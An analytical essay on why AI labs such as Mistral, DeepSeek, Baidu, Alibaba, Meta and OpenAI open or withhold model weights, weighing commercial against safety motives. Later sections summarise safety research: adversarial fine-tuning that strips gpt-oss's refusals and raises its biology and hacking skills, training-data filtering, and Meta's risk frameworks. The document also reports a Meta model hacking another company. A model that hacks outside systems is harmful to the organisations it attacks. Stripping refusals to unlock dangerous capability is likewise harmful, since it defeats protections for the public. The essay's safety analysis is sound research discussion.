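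Users noticed around the same time that Mistral had removed the phrase "Committing to open models" from its website. It soon put back some wording about open models, but people were already comparing it to OpenAI. Sifted's *Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024) quoted one forum user who wrote simply "GREED". Andreas Goeldi, an investor, told Sifted that Mistral would probably not fully carry out its early ideals, but added that companies struggle to make money from open source and must get people to pay somehow.

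Microsoft mattered to Mistral more as a distributor than as an investor. It would sell Mistral's models to its many cloud customers, and Mistral could charge more for a model that no other host could offer. Microsoft's money can't have been the main reason for closing the model. It invested €15 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024), about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first funding round. Mistral also planned to work with Amazon and Google, whereas Microsoft's licence for GPT-3 was exclusive.

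Sifted reported both the critics' complaints and the view that the uproar was overdone, and correctly noted that Mistral had always said it would sell commercial models. But in September Mistral had told businesses that closed APIs were a liability, and five months later it was selling them access to one. It had also planned to give paying customers the weights, and it dropped that part of the plan, at least for this model.

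On 28 February Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company was still working on open models and asked for patience, as The Decoder (2024) reported. Mistral released the larger Mixtral 8x22B under the Apache licence that April.

### From a research licence to Large 3

In July 2024, the day after Meta published Llama 3.1, Mistral let anyone download its next flagship, Mistral Large 2. The licence covered only research and other non-commercial use, and businesses had to buy a separate one. This arrangement was closer to Mistral's 2023 proposal, since paying customers could again have the weights.

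In 2025 Mistral again changed which models it kept back. In January it released a small model under the Apache licence and said it would gradually stop using the research licence for its general-purpose models. In May it launched Mistral Medium 3 as a closed model, but hinted that a large open one would follow within weeks. It released that model, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence almost seven months later, in December. For the first time since 2023, any company could use Mistral's largest model commercially for free.

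The strategic explanation fits this return quite well. When Mistral closed its flagship in February 2024, few open models could compete with it. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all giving away strong large models, so customers who wanted free weights could already get them. Mistral could still gain from a release because some European companies and governments wanted a model that was neither American nor Chinese. It also had more to sell alongside its models. In 2026 it described its business as including developer tools, applications and computing power, all of which are easier to sell with a good free model.

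Mistral's record is better evidence of a belief in open weights than Meta's or xAI's. It has released open-weight models every year since it was founded, often under a licence with almost no conditions, and it returned to that licence for its largest model when it could have kept its research licence. But it hasn't given away a flagship model that it had a good chance of selling.

In 2026 Mistral continued to offer both commercial and open-source models, as Glover's *Mistral AI* described in March. By July its featured products included general models such as Medium 3.5 and Small 4, and specialised ones for speech, documents and programming, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Around the start of December it released Clipstral, an Apache-licensed model with 1.24 billion parameters that helps people search images, video and text. OpenAI's CLIP did a similar job, and Mistral gives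 up about as little by releasing a model like this as OpenAI did by releasing CLIP.

The company has also changed how it describes its mission. It still lists openness among its values, but it now says its founders wanted to "put frontier AI in everyone's hands". A free chatbot would satisfy that mission, though not the one from 2023.

### Rules announced in advance

Developers who rely on xAI's rule expect to get every model eventually but don't know when. Mistral's developers can count on getting some open models but can't tell which, since over two years its largest model has been closed, open for research, and fully open at different times. Mistral's approach is better for most people because they get more use from a current mid-sized model than from an old flagship.

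Announcing a rule of either kind, unlike dropping a promise, gives developers warning. A start-up that built on Mistral 7B in 2023 could read that paid models were coming and plan for them, whereas one that chose Llama after Zuckerberg's 2024 letter had no such warning about Muse Spark. We can also infer something about a company's motive from a rule if the company sets it before knowing how good its next model will be. xAI hadn't changed its mind when it kept Grok 4 closed, but it doesn't deserve much credit for conviction, because the rule was designed to require almost no sacrifice.

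A company can break a rule as easily as a promise. xAI decides when a successor is stable enough, so outsiders could not have shown that it was late in releasing Grok 3's weights if Musk hadn't also given a date. Customers who chose Grok because they expected to get the weights later now have less reason to believe Musk.

Some software companies have dealt with this problem by making the later change in license terms automatic. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB created, a company publishes its code at once but restricts commercial use. The restrictions lapse after a fixed period of at most four years. An AI company could do the same with weights, but some people would ignore the restrictions in the meantime, and the company could never withdraw the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous.

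## DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba: three Chinese companies, three directions

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made a broader promise than Musk or Mistral. In July 2024 a Chinese business publication asked him whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and Mistral in moving from open to closed models. "We will not change to closed source," he said, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He set no conditions and made no exception for his best model, so keeping even one flagship closed would break the promise.

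Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, opened its own models in 2025 after its chief executive, Robin Li, had spent 2024 arguing against open models. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, published its early models but later kept some of its largest ones closed. All three companies work under the same government and the same American limits on advanced chips, and none has led the world in AI for long, so these conditions don't explain why they chose differently.

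### Liang's reasons in 2024

Liang also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that then paid for all of DeepSeek's research. His interviewer asked how the company would protect itself if it gave its inventions away. He answered that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which kept learning how to make new things.

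Liang thought openness helped keep that team together. Researchers enjoy seeing other people build on their work, he said, and a company that publishes earns respect and attracts people. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Sutskever had also mentioned recruiting when he defended OpenAI's openness in 2016, but he expected OpenAI to stop sharing as AI got closer. Liang's reason still applies as AI advances, because DeepSeek will always need researchers.

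Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, which was probably close to true. DeepSeek had no outside investors and wasn't trying to build consumer products. It sold API access at a small margin, and Liang said that providing cloud services wasn't his main goal. Because DeepSeek had little income to protect, its promise was easy to make, and its actions after it became famous are much better evidence of its commitment.

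### DeepSeek's record after R1

R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 and helped push OpenAI into releasing gpt-oss. DeepSeek kept publishing weights afterwards, which suggests it wasn't doing so only to get noticed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, written in August 2026, found that the company had released all its models since R1 under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 preview on launch day.

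DeepSeek did the same on 10 September 2026 with V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model. It lists the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. DeepSeek (2026) said that Flash beat V4 Pro, its previous flagship, and that it would phase out Pro, although the name "Flash" suggests a small, cheap model released beside a better one. For a time, anyone could download the best model DeepSeek offered, whereas Meta, xAI and Mistral have all kept back better models than the ones they gave away.

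快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported on 8 November that DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1 Pro with some users. In one developer's test, it completed 32 of 50 tasks, compared with 24 for the August version of V4 Pro. Nobody outside the company knew when the full release would come. If DeepSeek sells V4.1 Pro without releasing the weights, Liang will have broken his promise.

### Whether openness costs DeepSeek anything

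In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for almost four hours, and in July a transcript leaked. The transcript is an imperfect source because software produced it from a recording, DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it, and 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, couldn't find the original audio in public. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. ChinaTalk also mentions reports that the leak made Liang so angry that he paused a funding round, which would suggest the transcript is genuine.

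According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek's vision required open source and that he couldn't have organised his staff without that vision. By contrast, he thought Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published its weights because it felt forced to. He also guessed that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and he thought any company that tried to keep a market that large for itself would meet so much resistance that it would fail. He therefore believed that restraint improved DeepSeek's chances of building AGI.

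Liang's most specific argument was about prices. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. If the hardware lasts five years, it brings in about six times what it cost. Liang said that openness had no effect on his business at that rate of return, but that it would at a hundredfold return.

Suppose DeepSeek spends $1 to answer a batch of requests and charges $6. Another company can download the same weights, but it runs them less efficiently and spends $8, so it can't profitably undercut DeepSeek. If DeepSeek charged $100, even a host that spent $20 could charge $50 and take most of the customers. In the terms of the release rule, DeepSeek keeps s low by keeping its prices low.

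The claim about efficiency is plausible. In the Chinese version of the V4.1 Flash announcement, DeepSeek (2026) invited companies that wanted to run the model on a large scale to get in touch, provided they had about 2,000 chips and a storage cluster. Much smaller systems can run the model, but not nearly as cheaply per request. DeepSeek had also published an analysis of its own costs in February 2025. ChinaTalk quotes its figures for R1 and its sister model, $562,027 a day at a margin of 545 percent, which is about six and a half times the cost of the computing. (DeepSeek called that income theoretical, because many people were using the models free or at a discount.)

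DeepSeek therefore gives up some revenue by releasing its weights, but less than it seems to. Liang told the investors that demand hardly depended on price at that level, and that doubling the price would almost double revenue. A company with closed weights could try that, but DeepSeek can't raise its price very far, because at some point other companies would begin to make money by hosting its model. It also earns nothing from the Chinese companies and government offices that installed R1 on their own machines in 2025, although many of them would never have sent their data to an API.

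Liang may have accepted the lower income willingly. According to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), he said that employees cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of its previous level. Executives raising money have reasons to tell such a story, but most would tell investors about rising prices instead.

DeepSeek's limited supply of chips is another reason it loses little from the release. Liang said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. When more people want a model than its maker can serve, the maker doesn't lose much by letting other companies serve some of them. Liang said he hoped others would run his models and worried only that they would do it badly.

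#### A slightly weaker promise

In 2024 Liang said flatly that DeepSeek would not close its models. In 2026 he said its strongest model would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing it. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) includes the full sentence but omits "probably" from its heading. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* keeps the qualification, saying that DeepSeek was "likely" to leave its most advanced models open.

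One word in a machine transcript is weak evidence. Liang's reason for staying open matters more, because he sees no benefit in closing and might change his mind if he saw one. Zuckerberg's "as long as it's helping us" was conditional in the same way. But Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs itself and would not give away a worse one, an assurance Zuckerberg never gave developers.

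DeepSeek now has more reason to seek commercial returns. The Low Down reported that the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, and translated some of the investors' questions. Asked whether DeepSeek could learn from Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang said the comparison failed because Bell Labs didn't need to commercialise its work, "whereas we explicitly do". He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling API access.

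But Liang put up 40 percent of the new money himself, so his investors have less power over him than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Among these companies, DeepSeek's record since 2025 is the best evidence for the conviction explanation. That evidence is incomplete because DeepSeek has generally trailed the best American models, so it has never had to choose between publishing a model and keeping a worldwide lead.

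### Robin Li's case for closed models

Baidu launched its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023, earlier than most of its Chinese competitors. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* reported that people inside the company argued intensely about whether to open the model. They decided against it because several other companies were sure to publish models, so it would make little difference if Baidu did too. Zuckerberg used almost the same argument in 2024 to justify releasing Llama. Both conclusions are reasonable, because adding one more free model reduces both the risk and the benefit to the company releasing it.

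In a leaked speech to employees in April 2024, Li's main argument was that closed models let Baidu earn money, and that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent" (TechNode, 2024). Three months later Liang, who had a hedge fund's backing, said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem.

Li also argued that the comparison with Linux was wrong. In *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*, Liu (2024) reported his complaint that the open models on the market were mostly small and that nobody had proved them at scale. A programmer who reads Linux's code can see what each part does and improve it, but someone who looks at a model's weights can't tell why the numbers are what they are. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* reports that he alluded to a Chinese saying that the flames rise high when everyone gathers firewood,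 and said this doesn't happen with open models. He was largely right, and Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Linux three months later had the same weakness.

His argument about cost was weaker. He said that a closed model would be cheaper to run and respond faster than an equally capable open one. A large provider can usually run a model more cheaply than a customer can, because its many users keep its chips busy. But that advantage comes from hosting, and a provider can host an open model just as well. DeepSeek hosted its open models and charged a small fraction of what OpenAI did.

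By July 2024 Li was calling open models an "intellectual tax", according to Zhang (2025). The Chinese phrase refers to money people waste because they don't know any better.

### Baidu opens Ernie

Seven months later he changed Baidu's policy. On 13 February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would make Ernie Bot free from April. The next day it promised to open-source its upcoming Ernie 4.5 models from 30 June.

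Baidu started early but then lost ground. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu had claimed more than 100 million Ernie users by the end of 2023 but now faced competition from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2025) reported that revenue from Baidu's older business, online marketing, fell 7 percent in the last quarter of 2024, while revenue from its AI cloud grew 26 percent. A popular free model benefits a company that rents out computers more than one that sells search advertising.

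On the earnings call that month, Robin Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models could greatly help adoption, because people try an open model out of curiosity. He also said that foundation models, open or closed, become valuable only when they solve real problems at scale. He was unusually candid in presenting the change as a way to gain users, as DeepSeek had just done, rather than as a matter of principle. He didn't say what had been wrong with his arguments from the year before.

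Stanford HAI supports his reading of R1's success. It concludes in a brief on Chinese open-weight models that users liked R1 because it was free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though it wasn't the best model for everything. Li had assumed that customers would choose the most capable and cheapest service, but many also wanted a model they could change.

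On 30 June 2025, the date it had promised, Baidu published ten Ernie 4.5 models under the Apache licence, the largest with 424 billion parameters. Li had spoken of opening Baidu's best models, but when the company released these, it had already been selling newer Turbo versions for two months. One of them, X1 Turbo, cost a quarter as much as R1, according to Zhang.

*Baidu's Multimodal Bids* describes two models that Baidu introduced together in November 2025. Baidu built Ernie 5, a very large model that works with several kinds of media, to compete with American companies, and kept it proprietary. The other, a small model for reading images and documents, had open weights. Baidu therefore only partly reversed its position, going from publishing no models to publishing its smaller and older ones.

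### Alibaba keeps the top of its range

Alibaba started with open weights, releasing Qwen-7B in August 2023 and a 72-billion-parameter version by that November. It released the weights of later generations too, usually in many sizes at once so that developers could choose one to fit their hardware. It also sold some closed versions through its cloud, but these got less attention.

The split became more obvious in 2025. In January, nine days after R1 came out, Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max through its API without releasing the weights. In April it published Qwen3 under the Apache licence, including the largest model in that release, which had 235 billion parameters. Five months later it launched Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. In February 2026 Alibaba released the weights of another large model, the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5.

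Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and cost $1.50 per million input tokens, and contrasted it with earlier Qwen flagships that were open. The flagships of 2023 and 2024 were open, but Alibaba had already withheld the weights of two Max models in 2025. *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that smaller Qwen4 models would arrive soon.

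TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) noted that customers get the model through QwenCloud, Alibaba's own service. The cloud business can explain why Alibaba offers both open and closed models. A start-up that adopts a small open Qwen model may rent an Alibaba server to run it, and later buy storage and other services from the company. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it needs many such customers.

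Few customers could run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, because even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If Alibaba published the weights, most customers would rent the model from a cloud company, which might be one of Alibaba's competitors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alibaba earns $5 million a year from access to a small model. If it publishes the weights, it keeps $2 million of that, but a thousand new companies adopt the model and 300 of them each spend $50,000 a year on Alibaba's servers, raising its revenue to $17 million. Its flagship earns $100 million a year because nobody else can offer it. If Alibaba released those weights too, it would keep $40 million and gain perhaps $30 million from new users, for a total of about $70 million, while rival clouds took the rest. Alibaba should therefore release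 the small model's weights and keep the flagship closed.

The model's quality gave Alibaba another reason to keep it closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported the company's claim that Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests. If that is right, customers couldn't download anything as good for programming, and Alibaba could charge for the better performance.

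This fits the strategic explanation well and doesn't require Alibaba's managers to have changed their minds about openness. It also shows that having a cloud business doesn't by itself determine whether a company keeps releasing open weights. Nvidia benefits no matter who runs its models, while Alibaba benefits only when people run Alibaba's models on Alibaba's computers.

### Moonshot's twelve-day delay

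Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has no comparable cloud business and depends much more on people paying for its models. Unlike Alibaba, it still opened its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October 2026, after removing material about hacking from the training data, and published the weights on 4 November. A month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

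| Model | Launched | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 (Baidu) | March 2025 | After three and a half months |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters (Alibaba) | April 2025 | At launch |
| Ernie 5 (Baidu) | November 2025 | Closed at launch |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | September 2026 | At launch |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | After 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 2026 | Closed at launch |

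For twelve days Moonshot was the only company that could sell the model, which was long enough to sign up curious developers but much too short to recover the cost of training. The delay may simply have given hosting companies time to prepare. A small company that few foreign customers know may also need to release open weights before they will consider it, as was the case for Mistral in 2023. Moonshot's choice looks generous beside Alibaba's, but it could reflect either conviction or a bet that fame will bring in revenue later.

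### What the Chinese government allows

The Chinese government also influences these companies' decisions. It has encouraged open models, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a stronger open-source community. Widely used Chinese models give China influence abroad and make it harder for the United States to cut the country off. But the government also regards AI as a strategic technology and may not want rivals to have China's best models. In 2026 the press reported talks about limiting overseas access to them.

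On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it proposed to control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps and APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

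The exemption covers models that are already public, including R1, V4.1 Flash and the open Qwen models, which the government couldn't recall anyway. A new model isn't public until its maker publishes it, so the first release of its weights could itself count as an export that needs permission. Even with simpler licensing, a company would have to wait for permission and might not get it.

Companies would need no such permission to sell the same model to foreigners through an API. The draft therefore makes closed models slightly more attractive to companies with foreign customers, but it might also lead some companies to publish weights before the final rules arrive. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it launched a month after the draft came out, but the rules can't be the main reason, because it had also withheld the weights of Max models in 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1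 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft, so the proposal didn't stop open releases.

The rules could make it harder to tell whether Liang's promise depended on DeepSeek's interests. If V4.1 Pro appears without weights, he may have decided that he can earn more by keeping them, or officials may have refused to let him publish them, and outsiders might not know which.

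## Whether safety concerns explain the reversals

OpenAI and Meta both gave safety as a reason for withholding weights, and both later released weights that they said they had tested. Moonshot removed material about hacking from its training data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Perhaps these companies were responding to evidence about danger, and competition mattered less than the timing of their releases suggests.

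### Why a supporter of openness might withhold a model

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop people from training the safeguards away. Before a release, it therefore has to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could make, including whether that version could help people make a biological weapon.

Models have also become more capable. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news. By July 2025 it was treating ChatGPT Agent as capable of helping beginners create known biological threats. Someone who sincerely wants models to be open only below a certain level of danger might have published Llama 2 and kept Muse Spark closed without changing their mind.

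If safety concerns explain the reversals, the record should show that companies set their thresholds before they knew how a particular model would score. It should also show that they tested each model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed, published the results, and used them to decide what to release, whatever rivals were doing. The staged release of GPT-2 came fairly close to this.

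The last prediction is hard to check because outsiders mostly see the tests that models passed. A company that shelves a model after a bad test result has little reason to disclose it.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its Preparedness Framework already classed a model as "High" in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to that level by trying to do so themselves with OpenAI's own training methods. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

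They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing and was as capable as before. They then trained it in biology, teaching it to search the web and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find hidden text.

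The biology training worked fairly well, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on one test and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than a version of R1 that could search the web. It was still worse than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions.

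The hacking training improved gpt-oss very little. The model still scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. It mostly failed because of general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

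OpenAI reported that its internal safety advisory group had reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The tests were a serious attempt to find the worst case, and much better evidence than the usual test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was fairly small, that they hadn't tried restoring the dangerous biology texts OpenAI had filtered out before training, and that they hadn't given rival open models the same hostile training. That last omission probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

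#### Danger compared with what is already available

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. Another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and they concluded that the added risk was small.

It is sensible to measure how much danger a release adds beyond that of models already available, but doing so makes the safety explanation hard to separate from the strategic one. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had less revenue to lose by publishing a comparable model, and publishing one would also have added less danger. Concern for profit alone or safety alone could therefore have led a company to release a model like gpt-oss in 2025 but not in 2023.

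Wallace and colleagues pointed out that measuring only the added danger also has a flaw. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. No company adds much, but after ten releases the best open model has gained 30 points and may have passed a level that everyone would have rejected if one release had reached it in a single step. They therefore recommended considering the total danger as well.

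OpenAI had announced the model months earlier, so the tests could have stopped the release but didn't prompt it. The July postponement counts in favour of the safety explanation because it delayed a release OpenAI had already advertised.

The tests may also help explain why OpenAI has released no general successor. After hostile training, gpt-oss was already about as capable in biology as o3 on some tests, and OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed model as High. A much stronger open model might well have crossed that threshold, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could eventually reach it. Safety concerns explain the lack of a successor since 2025 better than strategy does, though OpenAI could still have released a modestly improved model.

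### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. It replaced the framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, the same month it launched Muse Spark.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated "high" risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
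| Model rated "critical" | Stop development if the risk can't be reduced | Develop only while catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |
| Dangers covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over the AI |
| Hostile fine-tuning | No specific test | Test for it before releasing weights |
| Open models | "We intend to continue to openly release models" | Sharing weights is a benefit; no stated intention to continue |

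The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is mostly one of emphasis, although it looks like a loosening and the timing looks suspicious because Muse Spark was rated high before Meta added safeguards. The 2025 version also told staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate, at which point Meta could release it. The new wording suits a company that sells access to its models, since many of the intended safeguards run on the company's own servers.

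In other ways Meta made the framework stricter. In 2025 it counted a catastrophe as new only if people couldn't already cause it with existing tools, which could include other companies' models. In 2026 it switched to comparing against a world without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer dismiss a danger because a Chinese open model already poses it. Meta also promised to train a model in dangerous subjects before releasing its weights, to find the upper limit of its abilities, much as OpenAI had done.

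Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves each release under the 2026 framework. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the lab that builds the models, so he has an interest in the decision, even if he is conscientious.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta reported its tests of the first Muse Spark on 28 April 2026, about three weeks after the launch. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. With these safeguards, it rated the risk from Muse Spark inside the Meta AI app as moderate or lower.

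Muse Spark's refusals comfortably met Meta's standard. As an example, Meta's framework says a model should respond safely to at least 80 percent of a set of dangerous biology questions called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent when users try typical tricks to get round the safeguards. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of BioTIER requests under normal conditions. Meta was less worried about hacking. The model solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in a hacking test called CyBench, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent.

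Meta assessed Muse Spark for use in its own app and didn't publish a finding that the weights were too dangerous to release. But the high rating gave Meta a good reason to withhold them. Meta can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and Wallace and colleagues had shown how easily an attacker can train away a model's refusals. The rating is better evidence for the safety explanation than the unspecified "novel safety concerns" in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter.

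By OpenAI's measure, though, Muse Spark would have added fairly little danger. Meta compared it with three unnamed open models on the steps that usually stop people from making a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical steps, where the best open model scored 53.3, but it scored only 50 on the biological steps, where the best open model scored 56.3. On the practical work of carrying out an attack, it tied with the best open model at 92.

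Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 six months later, after extra safety training. It said the model had met the thresholds in what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta published detailed results with the model but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

It is hard to see what had made the model safe enough. A later version of Muse Spark was presumably at least as knowledgeable as the first. *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that in July Meta still relied on several layers of safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate or lower. More refusal training would help against casual users but not against the attacker Meta had promised to consider, one who can retrain the model. According to PyTorch's announcement, Meta also supplied software on release day for fine-tuning the model with reinforcement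 learning. Wallace and colleagues used that method to remove refusals, although a hospital or a bank would also use it to adapt the model to its work.

Meta may have had a good explanation for the result. It had already filtered dangerous material from Muse Spark's training data and may have filtered out more. Or it may have trained the open version on dangerous subjects and found that the model still fell below the threshold. It may also have changed the threshold when it renamed the framework. Meta didn't say in its announcement which of these, if any, was the reason.

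Meta had also committed to the release before it finished preparing the model. On 10 August it promised to release the weights, and Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. The nine weeks that followed left time for safety work, and Meta could still have cancelled. But competition better explains why it made the promise in August.

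Meta's treatment of its newer models also suggests that safety concerns do not fully explain its decisions. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. If the decision depended on a safety test, Meta could have said that the test was still to come. The small Muse Glimmer is the easiest release to defend on safety grounds, because Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, but it was also the model Meta had the least to lose by giving away.

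### The hacking incident in August

A few days before Zuckerberg published his August letter in favour of spreading AI widely, a Meta model hacked another company. Chan and Ortutay quoted Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI. He said that AI models had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wanted governments to pause the development of advanced AI.

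The incident doesn't show that open weights are more dangerous than closed ones, since a company can lose control of a model it has never released. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from AI's ability to hack, telling Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open systems helps people protect things such as voting and benefits systems.

Meta's quick promise to release a powerful model counts against the idea that safety determined its timing. A company guided mainly by its view of the danger would probably have tried to find out what had gone wrong before making that promise. Under its own framework, Meta is supposed to update a model's safety report after a major incident involving that model. It could have investigated during the nine weeks before the release, but it made the promise within days of the incident.

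### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker can't extract that knowledge simply by removing the model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

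The filtered models resisted these attacks well, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and Wallace and colleagues had given their attacker such a tool. Muse Spark Open is more than a hundred times larger than the models in this experiment, so the result may not fully apply to it.

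Filtering training data works only if companies do it thoroughly. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data it used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Making such a weapon requires facts about particular organisms, but hacking mostly requires an understanding of software, which a company can't remove if it wants to sell a good programming model.

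Moonshot still took a small commercial risk when it filtered material about hacking out of its training data, because customers who test their own defences might have preferred a model trained on it. Taking that risk is a clearer sign of concern about safety than setting a threshold that the model was going to pass anyway.

### The dispute after Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the same week Meta launched Muse Spark. Mythos had very strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic gave only a few partners access to it. Many people concluded that nobody should publish the weights of a model like that.

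They argue that defenders need time with a powerful model before attackers get one, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important software. Some repairs take months, and hospitals and small companies may be slow to install them. If an equally capable open model is released before the repairs are in place, many people can use it to attack the systems that are still vulnerable, and no company can cut off their access.

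Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, replied that people had made similar predictions about GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that the fear had passed both times. This is a reason to be sceptical of new predictions, but it is weak evidence about a model whose hacking skills are real. He more or less granted this, accepting that the danger was far more tangible this time and that hacking might be a point beyond which releasing weights is "morally grey".

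He also argued that few people could run such a model. He guessed it might have about 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end Nvidia chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day. An attacker would also need good software around the model. These requirements would stop a teenager, but a criminal group hoping for a ransom of several million dollars could pay the roughly $300,000 that a month of use would cost.

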